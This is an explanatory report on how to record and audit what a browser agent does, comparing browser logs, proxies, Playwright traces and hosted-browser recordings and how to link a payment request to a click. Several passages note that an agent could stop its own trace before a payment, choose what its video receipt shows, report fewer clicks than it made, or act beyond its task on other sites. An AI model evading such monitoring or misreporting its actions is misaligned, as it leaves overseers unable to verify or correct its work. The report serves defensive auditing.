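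The labels could in principle follow an agent's command into a browser that was already running. But one browser process handles requests from many tabs, so labeling that process might label the timed poll as well as the payment. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

The system built by Cui and colleagues tracks files as they pass from one process to another. It reconstructed the expected chain in all 30 runs of each configuration and added 0.2% to 3.5% to running time. It could show that another program later read an invoice the agent had downloaded, but it would not record the payment, because the researchers left tracking network connections to future work.

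In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) warn against matching an agent's actions to system events by time alone, because several activities may overlap. Their software links a command to a process only if it finds exactly one candidate. This rule still fails when the true process is missing from the record and a wrong one is the only candidate. Their portable collector samples the system at intervals, so it can miss events between samples. It also made test workloads take 62% to 409% longer. They tested the complete system in one run with AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Like AgentSight, none of the three has been tested on a browser agent in published work.

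### Choosing where to record

| | Browser log | Intercepting proxy | System monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Requests from the tabs, frames and workers it is attached to | Decrypted traffic from programs that use the proxy and trust its certificate | Processes, files and connections on the machine, plus request contents if probes fit the browser |
| Context | Tab, frame, initiator and sometimes the call stack | Address, headers, body and time | Process, parent process and files, but no tab or click |
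| Resistance to tampering by the recorded machine | Low, since other software there can stop the recorder or edit its file | High for saved entries if the proxy is on another machine, but traffic can go around it | Moderate, since removing the probes takes administrator rights |

An agent with command-line access could change settings or files on the recorded machine. A firewall outside the machine can close the gap in the proxy's coverage by blocking all web traffic that bypasses the proxy.

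Zheng and colleagues overstate the security of the points where AgentSight observes an agent by calling them "tamper-proof". Cui and colleagues state that their own system depends on the kernel and the program that loads the probes being trustworthy. The stored records also need protection, because AgentSight saves them by default in the current directory, where an agent with write permission could delete them. Sending records to another machine as they arrive would prevent this.

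For most browser agents, the best combination is a browser log and a proxy on a separate machine. The browser log supplies context, and the proxy's log provides a check on the browser's. If `POST /api/payments` appears only in the proxy's log, another program may have sent it or the browser recorder may have missed a tab. If it appears only in the browser's log, a service worker may have answered it or the request may have bypassed the proxy. Neither log will contain the email that the server sends to the supplier.

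## What do automation traces and hosted browsers save?

Browser logs and proxies record the €480 payment request but not the click on "Confirm". The software that operates the browser can record both in an automation trace, which puts actions, page states and requests on one timeline. Developers mostly use traces to find out why an automated test failed, but a trace of an agent's session can also show which button the agent pressed and what the browser sent around that time.

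### Inside a Playwright trace

If the agent operates the browser through Playwright, a trace can contain the following about the click, according to Playwright's *Trace viewer*:

- the command, how long it took, and the locator, which is the description Playwright used to find the button
- a log of Playwright's preparations, such as scrolling to the button and waiting until it is visible and enabled
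- three snapshots of the DOM, the browser's internal model of the page, from before the click, the moment of the click and afterwards
- the line of the controlling script that issued the command
- screenshots, and messages that the page's scripts wrote to the browser console
- network requests and responses, with their headers and bodies

The snapshot taken at the moment of the click is useful when a page changes between the agent's last screenshot and the click. If the amount beside "Confirm" changed from €480 to €840 in that time, the snapshot would contain €840. It also marks the exact position of the click.

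Console messages can explain a failure that the page describes only vaguely. In an example from Playwright's *Tracing* guide for AI agents, a checkout page displays "Payment processing failed". The console shows that the server answered the payment request with status 422 because the card number was missing.

Most of a trace file consists of images. In one 5.1 MB trace described on DZone, a website for software developers, the action log took up 1.2 MB and the network log 388 KB, while other files, including 276 screenshots and 40 DOM snapshots, took up about 3.4 MB. The trace also had 104 KB of call stacks from the controlling script. These show which line of the script triggered a click, but not which function on the web page sent a payment.

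### Settings that can lose the payment

Several of Playwright's options make sense for software tests but not for an agent that spends money. For automated test runs, Playwright's documentation recommends recording a trace only on the first retry of a failed test. If a payment agent ran this way, the first attempt would leave no trace, and the recorded retry might be a second payment. Another option records every run but deletes the traces of successful ones, so it would delete the trace of a payment to the wrong supplier if the script finished without an error.

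The `snapshots` option also controls network recording, according to Playwright's *Tracing* reference. Turning it off to save space loses the requests as well. By default, Playwright writes the trace at the end of the recording, so a crash before then can destroy it. The `live` option, added in version 1.59, writes the trace to disk as actions occur.

According to Playwright's *Release notes*, version 1.60 can start and stop a HAR recording through the same interface as a trace, and version 1.61 added WebSocket requests to both HAR recordings and traces. The notes do not specify whether this includes the messages sent over the connection. A team whose payment site uses WebSockets can check by sending a known message and looking for it in the trace.

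It is safer for the software that launches an agent to start and control the trace than to leave this to the agent. Playwright MCP is a server that gives AI agents tools for operating a browser. Once somebody enables its developer tools, the agent can also start and stop a trace. It could therefore stop recording before it clicks "Confirm", or never start.

The same concern applies to Playwright's "agentic video receipts", introduced in version 1.59. An agent can record a video of its work, highlight each action and add chapter titles such as "Done". The video helps a person review the work, but the agent chooses what to film and writes the captions.

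### Does the viewer select requests by time or by cause?

Playwright's Trace Viewer selects the network requests for an action by time. When a user double-clicks an action, the network list shrinks to the requests "made during that action". The documentation describes the selection as the action's time range, which the user can widen with a slider. It does not describe any check of what started a request.

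The command-line version is organised similarly. skills.sh's *Playwright Trace CLI* describes one command that displays an action's parameters, log, source line and snapshots. A separate command covers requests across the whole trace.

A time filter can hide the payment request. Suppose Playwright's click command ran from 10:15:01.950, when it began checking the button, to 10:15:02.030. The filtered list would include the analytics message, sent at 10:15:02.008, but not the payment request, sent at 10:15:02.040. Someone who looked only at this list might conclude that the click had sent nothing but a usage statistic.

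If the command instead ran until 10:15:02.100, the list would contain the payment but also the unrelated timed poll. The status check at 10:15:04.300 would be missing in both cases, though it could appear under a screenshot if the agent was taking one at that moment.

An investigator should therefore start with the full request list and extend the selection well past the end of the click. The selected requests are candidates, and linking one to the click requires other evidence, such as its initiator.

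A script that reads the trace file should also sort the requests first. According to the GitHub code change *cherry-pick(microsoft#24145): fix(snapshots): match resources by method*, the file stores requests in the order Playwright retrieved their response bodies. If the timed poll got its response before the payment did, the poll could come first in the file even though the browser sent it second. The code change makes Playwright sort the requests by a clock that only moves forward.

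### Browsers that run on a provider's servers

A hosted browser runs on a provider's computers, and the agent controls it over the internet. The provider can record the session without any software on the customer's machine. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser, Cloudflare Browser Run and Browserbase all offer such recording to agent developers, with different defaults. The table is based on AWS's *Session Recording and Replay*, Cloudflare's *Session recording* and Browserbase's recording documentation.

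| | AgentCore Browser | Browser Run | Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Page changes, clicks, scrolls, form entries, console messages, DevTools events and requests | Page changes, mouse and keyboard events, navigation and requests | Video, console messages, DevTools events and requests |
| On by default? | No | No | Yes |
| Retention | Files go to the customer's own storage; no period given | 30 days | Up to 30 days, or 24 hours on BYOS projects |
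| Maximum recording length | None given | 2 hours | None given |
| Tabs | A list of visited pages with time ranges; no separation by tab described | Separate events and requests for each tab | A separate video for each tab, up to 10 open at once |
| HAR export | None described | Yes, one tab at a time | By recording with Playwright |
| Masking | None described | Hides input fields in the replay | None described |
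| Known gaps | None listed | Canvas and WebGL graphics, media playback, and frames from other sites | Tabs opened while 10 others are recording |

Default recording settings matter most after an unexpected payment. A Browserbase customer who kept the defaults would have a video and a network log. A Cloudflare customer must request recording when the session starts and cannot add it when reconnecting later. An AWS customer must create a custom browser with recording enabled, provide a storage location and give the service permission to write there.

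A recording can be deleted before anyone notices a problem. If the agent paid the supplier on December 1 and the session ended that day, Cloudflare would delete its recording after December 31, and Browserbase's would no longer be available by then. A company that first saw the payment in its January accounts would have no recording to check unless it had saved a copy.

Browserbase lets customers download the videos as MP4 files, but these do not contain the network requests, so the company would also need to export the network log. After the deadline, Browserbase responds to requests for a replay with "Replay not found". It returns the same message for a session it never recorded, so the message does not show whether a recording once existed.

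AWS saves the recording in the customer's own storage, where the customer can decide how long to keep it. Its guide is inconsistent about whether the files are uploaded when the session ends or in batches during the session. A team that needs records to survive a crash should end a test session abruptly and check which files arrived.

Cloudflare makes its replays with rrweb, an open-source library that records changes to the DOM and reconstructs the page from them. Its files are smaller than video files, but a reconstruction can differ from what the agent saw. Payment forms often sit in a frame from another company's site, and the replay would leave out that frame's contents.

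Browserbase also used rrweb before it switched to video. Dhami (2026), a growth engineer at Browserbase, writes on the company's site that the old replays "constantly broke" and that customers stopped trusting them. Browserbase's *Session recording (rrweb)* adds that the old replay interface covers only the primary tab, starts at the first page load, and fails on some sites that block it. Cloudflare's version does record each tab separately. Browserbase has an interest in promoting its new feature, but it had also chosen and sold the old one.

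Video can expose private data, since it can show whatever the agent types in plain view. Browserbase recommends switching off both the video and the logs for sessions with passwords or other sensitive data, which leaves no recording of a payment made in such a session. Cloudflare hides the contents of input fields, so its replay would not show the €480 typed into the form. But its network record includes request bodies, and the guide mentions masking only for the replay. The HAR file could therefore still contain the amount, and possibly login secrets.

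**Network data.** Cloudflare has the most direct HAR export of the three. The customer requests the file for one target, usually one tab. If an "unsubscribe" link opened a second tab, the request that cancelled the subscription would be in the second tab's file. The guide does not explain where a service worker's requests go, so a team should test this on any site that uses one.

Browserbase returns network activity as DevTools events through its logs interface. For a HAR file, it recommends recording locally with Playwright's tracing feature, which must be set up before the session. AWS lists requests, responses and DevTools events in its console and saves the recording as compressed JSON files. Converting those files to HAR would take extra software.

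AWS's live view lets a person take control of the browser during a session. The recording labels clicks as "user actions", and AWS's guide does not describe a field that separates a person's clicks from the agent's. If someone took over just before the click on "Confirm", the company would need its own record of the handover to establish whether the person or the agent made the payment.

Like browser logs and proxies, these recordings don't capture what happens on the payment site's server. Hyperbrowser, another hosted-browser company, says its recordings don't include server-side logs or database changes.

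### Exports from consumer products

The makers of consumer browser agents, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, determine what a user or administrator can export. An export of the conversation differs from an export of the browser's activity. The conversation might contain the agent's statement that it paid the supplier €480, but it would not establish when or how many times the agent clicked, or whether the server returned pay_731.

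A company can check what an export contains before it trusts an agent with payments. It can have the agent change a harmless setting on a test account, then look in the export for the time of the click and the request's address and body. It should repeat the check from an administrator's account, because administrators and users may have access to different records.

Customers generally cannot attach another recorder to a browser that runs on the product maker's servers, but they may be able to record the agent's clicks separately if it works in a browser on their own computer.

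### Logging clicks independently of the agent

A Playwright trace lists the actions that Playwright itself performed. Many agents do not use Playwright. Some are browser extensions, and others move the mouse through the operating system. Playwright could connect to such an agent's browser and record the browser's network requests, but the trace's action list would not contain the agent's click on "Confirm".

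LiteAgent, the recording tool from *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, avoids this problem by observing the page instead of the agent's commands. It works in four steps:

1. LiteAgent connects to the agent's browser through a debugging port, an entry point for the DevTools protocol.
2. It runs a script on any page that is already open. The script contains event listeners, pieces of code that the browser runs when a click, scroll or keystroke occurs.
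3. It tells the browser to run the same script on every new page and after every navigation, so that the listeners survive when the agent moves to another page.
4. When the agent clicks, a listener collects the details and passes them to a Python function, which writes them to a database.

The database entry for the payment would contain the action type, the button's identifier and its position in the page's structure, the page address, and the time since the previous action. An entry for typing would also contain the value entered.

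The researchers used LiteAgent with six agents of different designs. Agents that run as desktop programs start their own browsers, so the researchers had to change the agents' code slightly to open the debugging port. For extensions, LiteAgent starts a Chromium browser with the port already open and installs the agent in it. It gives the extension DoBrowser its task by typing "do" and the instructions into the browser's search bar. Because LiteAgent cannot easily read the extension's pop-up window, it treats the agent as finished when a time limit expires.

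Researchers can use the resulting log to check what an agent says it did. In one shopping task, the researchers counted the task as complete only if the log showed that the agent had clicked "add to cart" only once, for the right product, and then clicked the checkout button. They compared the results of such checks with the screen recordings. The same kind of rule could detect a second click on "Confirm" even if the agent reported only one.

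An agent's report can differ from its clicks without any attempt to deceive. The agent may forget an earlier attempt in a long session, or the software around it may repeat a command that seemed to fail. A listener on the page would record each click that arrived, including any missing from the agent's report.

LiteAgent's log would need to include the full date and time of each action to be useful alongside a HAR file. It stores the interval since the last action, while a HAR file gives the date and time of each request. To place the click at 10:15:02.000, an investigator would have to know when the log started and add up all the intervals up to the click. One missing or inaccurate interval would make the calculated time of every later action wrong.

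The listeners also miss some actions. An agent that submits the form with a line of JavaScript may produce no click, and one that sends the payment through its own HTTP client bypasses the page. A listener cannot distinguish the agent's click from one by a person at the same computer. A hostile page could also add false entries, because the page's scripts can call the logging function that LiteAgent provides for its listeners.

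## Which recorded requests changed something on the server?

The payment example has four requests, but a real session usually has hundreds. In ClawBench, the benchmark of everyday tasks on live websites, the median run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 710 requests. People who did the same tasks by hand sent a median of 777, according to Zhang and colleagues. Most of these requests fetch parts of a page or report to advertisers. An investigator looks for the state-changing requests, which make the server alter stored data or act on the world, for example by sending a payment.

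A HAR file has no field that records whether a request changed something on the server, so the investigator has to work it out from each request's method, address and body, and from the response.

### Safe and unsafe methods

The HTTP standard, RFC 9110, divides methods into safe and unsafe. A safe method is essentially read-only, so a browser that uses one is not asking the server to change anything. IANA's official *HTTP Method Registry* lists GET as safe, and also HEAD, which fetches only a response's headers. Infusionsoft's developer guide, *HTTP Methods*, lists POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE among the unsafe methods. PUT usually replaces a record, and PATCH changes part of one.

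Both lists also show which methods are idempotent, meaning that several identical requests should have the same effect as one. DELETE is idempotent and POST is not. A second request to delete the same record should therefore change nothing further, but a second POST /api/payments could pay the supplier again.

Suppose the analytics message in the example uses POST, and the poll and the status check use GET. The four requests would then sort like this:

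| Request | Method | Judged by method | Judged by contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics message, +8 ms | POST | Unsafe | Adds a usage statistic, with no effect on the user's account |
| Payment, +40 ms | POST | Unsafe | Submits €480 and a payee, and gets back the new identifier pay_731 |
| Timed poll, +95 ms | GET | Safe | Reads news unrelated to the payment |
| Status check, +2.3 s | GET | Safe | Reads the payment's progress |

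The method narrows four requests to two. The analytics message technically changes stored data too, because the site's owner keeps the statistic. The investigator therefore has to decide which requests cause changes and which of those changes matter to the user.

The method is much less helpful on live sites. Zhang and colleagues sorted 177,687 POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests, leaving out those that would have completed a task. Tracking and advertising accounted for 57.1%. Another 41.5% were either checks by content delivery networks, which often test whether a visitor is a bot, or requests that used POST only to read data. Logins, shopping carts and form validation made up about 1%.

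Only 464 requests, or 0.26%, contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment". The researchers inspected these and found checkout drafts, set-up messages for card forms and price quotes, none of which triggered an irreversible action. The remaining requests could still include consequential ones that contained no such word.

### When the method is misleading

Developers can ignore the HTTP standard and let GET requests change data. Pellegrino's conference slides, *Deemon*, give the example of a shop that changes a user's password when it receives `GET /change_pwd.php?password=pwnd`. An attacker could put that address in an invisible image on another site, and a visitor's browser would request it with the visitor's cookie for the shop. Browsers now withhold many cookies from such cross-site requests, but they would still send them with a GET request from the shop's own pages. Some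 "unsubscribe" links also change data through a GET request.

The standard requires a site's owner to block deletion through addresses such as `page?do=delete` when the request uses a safe method. *#19.1 HTTP method 共同研究會* (2022), the notes from a developers' meetup, reproduces the passage. But the standard also accepts that a safe request may have side effects, as thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* points out. An older version, *RFC 2616, Section 9*, adds that users cannot be held accountable for side effects they did not request. That exemption is reasonable for somebody whose browser loaded a hidden image, but less reasonable for an agent that followed a link labelled "unsubscribe".

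Some POST requests only read data. A search with many filters may not fit in a URL, and GET has no agreed way to carry a body, so developers often send searches as POST. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines QUERY, a new method that can carry a body but is not meant to change anything on the server. A rule that counts every request except GET and HEAD as a change will misclassify QUERY requests too. Existing sites will keep sending searches as POST until their developers rewrite them.

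**GraphQL.** With GraphQL, a language for requesting data, a page sends all its operations to one address, often as POST. An operation of type `query` reads data, and one of type `mutation` changes it. If the payment site used GraphQL, the body might be:

```json
{
  "operationName": "Pay",
  "query": "mutation Pay($amount: Int!) { createPayment(amount: $amount) { id } }",
  "variables": {"amount": 480}
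}
```

In a GraphQL request, the JSON field is called `query` even when it holds a mutation, so searching for that word doesn't distinguish reads from writes. A status check could use the same address and method as a mutation, and only its body would show that it was a read. One body can also define several operations, in which case `operationName` selects the one that runs.

Some sites save bandwidth by using persisted queries, where the browser sends a short code for an operation whose text the server already has. To find out whether the code stands for a read or a payment, the investigator needs either an earlier request that contained the full text or the script that generated it.

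A page can pack several operations into one request, such as nine reads and a payment. The whole batch has one address and one method, and the response may have status 200 even if the payment failed. The recorder should split the batch and store each operation with its own result.

Other sites send data in binary formats such as Protocol Buffers, which identifies fields by number instead of name. The €480 might appear in field 3 as 48000, the amount in cents. An investigator who doesn't have the site's definition of the format could make two test requests that differ only in the amount and compare the bytes. The address sometimes helps too, because some of these systems include a function name such as `PaymentService/Create` in it.

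A WebSocket connection usually opens with a GET request, so a filter based on HTTP methods would label it safe whatever messages followed. Those messages have no method or status code. One site might send `{"type":"pay","amount":480}` and another a few bytes of binary data, so the investigator has to learn each site's message types separately.

### WebArena-Verified

Benchmark designers have an easier job, because they know in advance what each task should do and can write a rule for the request they expect. WebArena is a set of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. The software company ServiceNow has released a corrected version called WebArena-Verified. Its evaluator compares the network traffic from an agent's run, saved as a HAR file, with the task's rules.

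ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* describes three labels for requests: navigation, mutation and other. A GET request that loads a page is a navigation. The evaluator recognises page loads by two headers that the browser adds, `sec-fetch-dest: document` and `sec-fetch-mode: navigate`. POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE indicate mutations.

The guide is unclear about whether a mutation also needs those two headers. An ordinary HTML form sends them when it loads a new page, but a script that uses `fetch` sends other values. If the evaluator requires them, it would label the script's POST /api/payments "other". Anyone adapting the software to another site should test this with a known request.

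A rule can match the address, its query parameters, a form body, headers and the response status. One of ServiceNow's examples checks that the agent opened a sales report for February 2023. It ignores the session identifier and timestamp in the address, which change from run to run. A rule for the payment might look like this:

```json
{
  "evaluator": "NetworkEventEvaluator",
  "last_event_only": false,
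  "expected": {
    "url": "__PAYMENTS__/api/payments",
    "headers": {"referer": "__PAYMENTS__/confirm"},
    "response_status": 202
  }
}
```

`__PAYMENTS__` stands for the site's address, and `referer` is the page that sent the request. Because `last_event_only` is false, any matching request satisfies the rule. Setting it to true makes the evaluator check only the latest event, which suits a task that should end on a particular page but suits the payment less well, because the status check comes after it.

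The rule would confirm that the expected request occurred but would not detect an extra one. If the agent clicked twice and paid €960, it would still pass because the first request satisfies the rule. Tasks that only retrieve information may have no network rule, according to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*. An agent could then delete a customer record while finding the right answer and still pass.

ServiceNow also notes that network rules cannot check how a page looked, what text it displayed or what its scripts had stored in memory, and that someone has to capture the traffic during the original run. The evaluator can recheck that traffic later without the website.

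#### Does it check the server's data?

El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues created WebArena-Verified and presented it at a workshop in December 2025. In their abstract, *WebArena Verified*, they write that they "verify backend state for state-changing tasks". Backend state is the data stored on the server, so this suggests they check the site's database or something similar.

The released software's evaluators, however, use only the agent's response and the recorded traffic, according to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026). They also run with the websites switched off, when there is no database to query. The abstract may describe an earlier version, since it gives the benchmark's hard subset as 137 tasks and the release has 258. Or it may treat a successful request as evidence of the server's state. Either way, a pass in the released version means that the browser sent the right request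 and got the expected response, not that the evaluator checked the stored data.

The original WebArena checked the resulting state of the website for some tasks. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) keeps those older checks for its agent, Baya, which can finish a task without the browser request that the new evaluator requires. An agent that achieved the right result without that request would fail the network rule.

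Checks that depend on the browser session can fail in a similar way. WorkArena is a benchmark of office tasks on ServiceNow's platform. When an agent submits a form, a script saves the new record's identifier in the browser, and the verifier later looks for it there. In trials described in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), a verifier running outside the original session reported a failure even though the record was in the database.

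Developers who control the site can avoid these inferences. The test sites in *WebPageBench* (2026) emit a named event for each step, with details such as the product and quantity. For quantities, the verifier uses the last event for each item, so an agent that adds two units and then a third fails a task that asked for two. Someone investigating another party's payment site would rarely have such events.

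### ClawBench and the terminal request

ClawBench, released in April 2026, applies rules to live sites, where a request the rules miss can place a real order. A person did each task by hand and marked its terminal request. During an agent's run, software uses the DevTools protocol to block any request that matches the marked one.

In the human reference runs, the software blocked the marked request every time and never blocked navigation traffic by mistake. This is good evidence that it recognises a request somebody has already identified, but weaker evidence of how it performs with agents, which may reach the end of a task by a different route from the person's.

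Some agent runs produced misleading matches. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put two products in the cart and started typing an address but never submitted the form. The shop's checkout software still sent a draft of the order, with the street, city and phone number empty, and the draft matched the rule. An investigator who saw only that match could have reported a purchase. In a DoorDash run, the agent judged the cart correct, but the final request lacked the required cart identifier, so the agent ordered nothing.

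Results on a newer set of 130 tasks show how much a request's contents matter. On the leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues maintain, a run must first produce a request that matches the rule, and a language model then judges whether the request's contents fulfil the instruction. As of May 2026, the top-ranked entry had produced a matching request in 63 tasks, but the judge had accepted the contents in only 24 of those tasks.

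Runs can also pass without a matching request. The success rates for the original 153 tasks correspond to about 215 passes across eight models, but only 111 of the 1,224 runs triggered the block, so at least 104 runs passed without a matching request. The scoring rules allow this in some cases, for example when a site requires phone verification that the agent cannot complete. An investigator therefore cannot tell how far an agent got from the absence of a terminal request.

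#### What blocking one request leaves out

Besides tasks with several irreversible steps, the designers of ClawBench excluded:

- payments and subscriptions with no safe point at which to block them
- changes to account settings that the researchers could not contain
- tasks that require an identity check or a code sent to a phone

These exclusions limit the harm from the marked task, but everything else the agent does still reaches the site. One agent, running Qwen 3.5, created an account on the scheduling site Doodle before submitting the poll it was supposed to make, and the software blocked only the poll.

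An agent can also leave the site that the rule covers. In one run, an agent meant to submit a rental application on Zillow turned the task into a contact message on another property site, viewit.ca. A rule for Zillow's address would not have matched that message. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the protection as specific to each task and do not claim that it prevents all side effects of browsing.

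In spring 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. These scores don't show what a current agent can do, because newer models have since replaced these three and the scores also depend on the software that ran the models.

### Detecting changes automatically

Marking requests by hand takes a person's time for every task and site. Security researchers have worked on automating this because of cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The attack is mainly useful if the request changes something, so a tool that looks for vulnerabilities must first find the state-changing requests.

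Pellegrino, Johns and colleagues (2017), in *Deemon*, the paper behind the slides, describe what they believe was the first automated tool for this. It works on a copy of a web application:

1. A tester records a series of GUI actions, such as changing a password, and Deemon repeats them in a browser.
2. A proxy records the requests. Meanwhile, an extension on the server records the functions that each request runs, including its database queries.
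3. Deemon removes the specific values, so that two password changes with different passwords look alike. It then links each kind of request to the kinds of query it causes.
4. It discards queries that occur more than once in the recording, on the assumption that they are routine.

The researchers tested Deemon on ten open-source applications, including shops, forums and invoicing software. Of 1,380 requests, 1,186 changed something on the server. Most of these changes were routine, such as renewing a session or logging a visit, and the last step reduced the number to 164. It reduced one shop's requests from 335 to 8, but a forum's only from 118 to 69.

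To check the last step, the researchers inspected the 285 kinds of query it had discarded. All of them handled sessions, logging, activity tracking or caches. Deemon found 14 previously unknown vulnerabilities in four of the applications, some of which let an attacker take over an account or a whole website.

Deemon's method would need changes before anyone used it on browser agents. If an agent clicked "Confirm" twice, the payment query would occur twice, and Deemon's last step could discard it as routine, even though a duplicate payment is what an investigator would most want to catch. Deemon also needs access to the server's software and database, so a company could run something similar on its own site but not on its bank's. The 2017 version supported only PHP applications with MySQL databases.

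A later tool, *JAW*, analyses the JavaScript that runs in the browser, which an outsider can usually obtain. It found 12,701 requests that an attacker might be able to forge, in 87 of 106 applications. The researchers used 203 of these requests to build working attacks against seven applications. JAW can therefore help an investigator list the requests that a page can send, but that list will be much longer than the list of those that change something important.

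The ten applications in the Deemon study and the 106 in the JAW study came from Bitnami, a catalogue of ready-to-install software. The closest test on current live sites is the ClawBench audit of 177,687 requests, which is useful for describing ordinary traffic. However, ClawBench could not measure how many state-changing requests its sorting missed, because it had no access to the sites' databases.

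### Sorting traffic from an unfamiliar site

Deemon's assumption about routine traffic is still useful without access to the server. Before the agent starts, somebody can leave the logged-in page open for several minutes and record what it sends. The timed poll would appear in this recording, so the click probably did not cause it. Repeated requests can still matter, as in the double payment, so repetition alone is not a reason to discard a request.

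Requests to known advertising and analytics companies can be checked last. Requests to other outside companies need more care, because many shops send card payments through a separate provider.

The investigator can then search the remaining addresses, bodies and WebSocket messages for values from the task. For the payment, these would include the payee and the amount, written as 480, 480.00 or 48000. Ordinary text search won't find values in encrypted or compressed bodies, and a deletion request may contain only a record's identifier. A new identifier in a response, such as pay_731, is also a good sign that the server created something.

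Repeating one action by itself on a test account can help to identify requests whose effects are still unclear. Until then, "unknown" is a better label for them than "read-only". POST /api/payments doesn't need this test, because its body contains the amount and the payee. Its 202 status shows only that the server accepted the request, so other evidence is needed to prove that the payment went through.

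## How can a request be linked to the click that caused it?

The body of the POST /api/payments request shows a €480 payment to the supplier, but it doesn't show that the click on "Confirm" caused the request. A timer or the agent's previous action could have triggered it. The weakest evidence for a link is that the request came soon after the click. The browser's record of which code sent the request is stronger evidence, and a log of each step from click to request, made by a modified browser, is stronger still. The strongest evidence is an identifier for the click inside the request. Each stronger form of evidence takes more preparation before the agent starts, and the identifier usually needs the site's cooperation too.

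### Requests that start soon after the click

A time window links a click to every request that starts within a set interval after it. This method needs only the times of the click and the requests, so it works with a HAR file, a proxy log or a Playwright trace.

Suppose that the analytics message in the example comes from a script that reports clicks to the site's owner. Suppose also that the page sets a two-second timer when it receives the payment response at 310 milliseconds, and that this timer sends the status check at 2.3 seconds. A window of 1.5 seconds then gives this result:

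| Request | Time after the click | In the window? | Did the click cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics message | 8 ms | Yes | Yes |
| POST /api/payments | 40 ms | Yes | Yes |
| Timed poll | 95 ms | Yes | No |
| Status check | 2.3 s | No | Yes |

The window misclassifies two of the four requests. Extending it to three seconds would include the status check, but it would still wrongly include the poll. Cutting it to 50 milliseconds would exclude the poll, but nobody would know to choose that length without already knowing which requests the click caused. If a site checks the form before it sends the payment, 50 milliseconds could also be too short to include the payment request.

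The number of false links depends on the background traffic. If a page polls every *T* seconds and the click comes at a random moment, a window of *W* seconds contains a poll with probability *W/T*, as long as *W* is shorter than *T*. With a poll every 30 seconds, a 1.5-second window contains one after 5% of clicks, and a five-second window after about 17%. If a page sends *r* background requests per second in total, the window contains *r* × *W* unrelated requests on average. On a busy page that sends two per second, a 1.5-second window contains an average of three. A recording of the idle page gives an estimate of *r*.

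The window also has to start no later than the mouse press, because some sites act on the press. The browser's `click` event comes after the release, so a window that starts with that event would miss any request already sent on the press.

### Initiators and call stacks

Chromium's protocol definition lists six types for the initiator that the DevTools protocol attaches to a request: `parser`, `script`, `preload`, `SignedExchange`, `preflight` and `other`. The `preflight` type marks a request that the browser sends to check whether a server permits another request, and the initiator can include that other request's identifier.

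The type alone does not help link the payment request to the click, because scripts started all four requests. The payment request's call stack is more useful because it includes the button's handler if that handler calls `fetch` directly.

An ordinary call stack covers only the code that is currently running. By the time of the status check, the handler has finished, and the stack contains just the function that the timer called. Chromium can also keep asynchronous parent stacks, which record where the code set a timer or started waiting for a response. It keeps zero steps by default, so the recorder uses `Debugger.setAsyncCallStackDepth` to set how many to keep.

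With parent stacks, the status check and the timed poll might look like this, with the latest function first and invented names:

```text
Status check, 10:15:04.300
  checkStatus
  --- timer, set by ---
  showPending
  --- wait for response, started by ---
  sendPayment
  confirmClicked

Timed poll, 10:15:02.095
  fetchNews
  --- repeating timer, set by ---
  startPage
```

The call stack for the status check leads back to `confirmClicked`, and the one for the poll leads back to `startPage`, which ran when the page loaded, minutes before the click. The call stacks therefore correct both of the time window's errors.

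The recorder can get a list of the listeners attached to "Confirm" from the browser and compare their script and line numbers with those of `confirmClicked`. This is harder on sites built with frameworks such as React, which usually attaches its listeners to a container around the whole application. Somebody may then have to read the site's code, where function names are often single letters.

A call stack identifies the code that sent a request, but not the click that triggered it. If the agent clicked "Confirm" twice, the two payment requests would have identical stacks, and only their times would show which click caused each one.

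Some requests, such as a payment from an ordinary HTML form, have no useful call stack. A WebSocket's initiator describes what opened the connection, but the protocol provides no initiator for the messages sent over it, so the recorder would have only the time to link a payment sent as a WebSocket message to a click. When a service worker forwards a payment, the forwarded request does not have the page's call stack, so the recorder first has to match it to the page's own request by address and body.

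Values in the requests provide separate evidence of how they are linked. If the status check's address contains pay_731, the page most likely got that identifier from the payment response. An investigator can make this link from a HAR file or a proxy log, without call stacks.

### Does the user-gesture flag recognise an agent's click?

Chromium's `hasUserGesture` flag marks requests that a user's action initiated, but it does not identify which action. The flag is false by default, so a false value may mean only that nothing set it. Selenium's *Class RequestWillBeSentEventArgs* shows that the flag was still in version 151 of the protocol.

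Chrome also records user activation, which is whether somebody has recently interacted with the page. It uses this, for example, to stop pages from opening pop-ups on their own. A click activates the page for five seconds (Eric, 2020, *Browser Basics User Gestures*). According to a comment in Chromium's code, this is long enough to allow for slow network connections but short enough that an unattended page doesn't seem active. Opening a window can use up the activation early, according to *Transient activation* in MDN's reference for web developers.

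Chrome for Developers' *Making user activation consistent across APIs* describes how Chrome used to track activation with tokens, which gave inconsistent results across browser features. Activation is now a state of the whole window. If `hasUserGesture` follows that state, the payment and the timed poll would both have the flag, because both fall within five seconds of the click.

The flag can also be missing from a request that a click caused. In *Improve ResourceRequestInfo::HasUserGesture API docs*, the Chromium developer jochen called the name of a similar internal flag misleading. A request that opened a page in a new window lacked that flag even when a user's gesture had triggered the request.

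For an agent, the result also depends on how it clicks. Nguyen (2023), in *[user-activation] Fix html/user-activation/activation-trigger-pointerevent.html WPT*, a bug report for Safari's browser engine, quotes the HTML standard's rule that only trusted events cause activation. Trusted events are those that the browser generates, rather than a page's script.

| How the agent clicks | Likely effect on activation |
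|---|---|
| It moves the mouse through the operating system | Activates the page, like a person's click |
| It sends a mouse event through the DevTools protocol, as Playwright normally does in Chromium | Activates the page |
| An extension or page script calls the button's `click()` function | Does not activate the page by itself |
| Puppeteer, another browser-automation library, runs a script that calls `click()` | Puppeteer asks the browser to treat the script as a user gesture |

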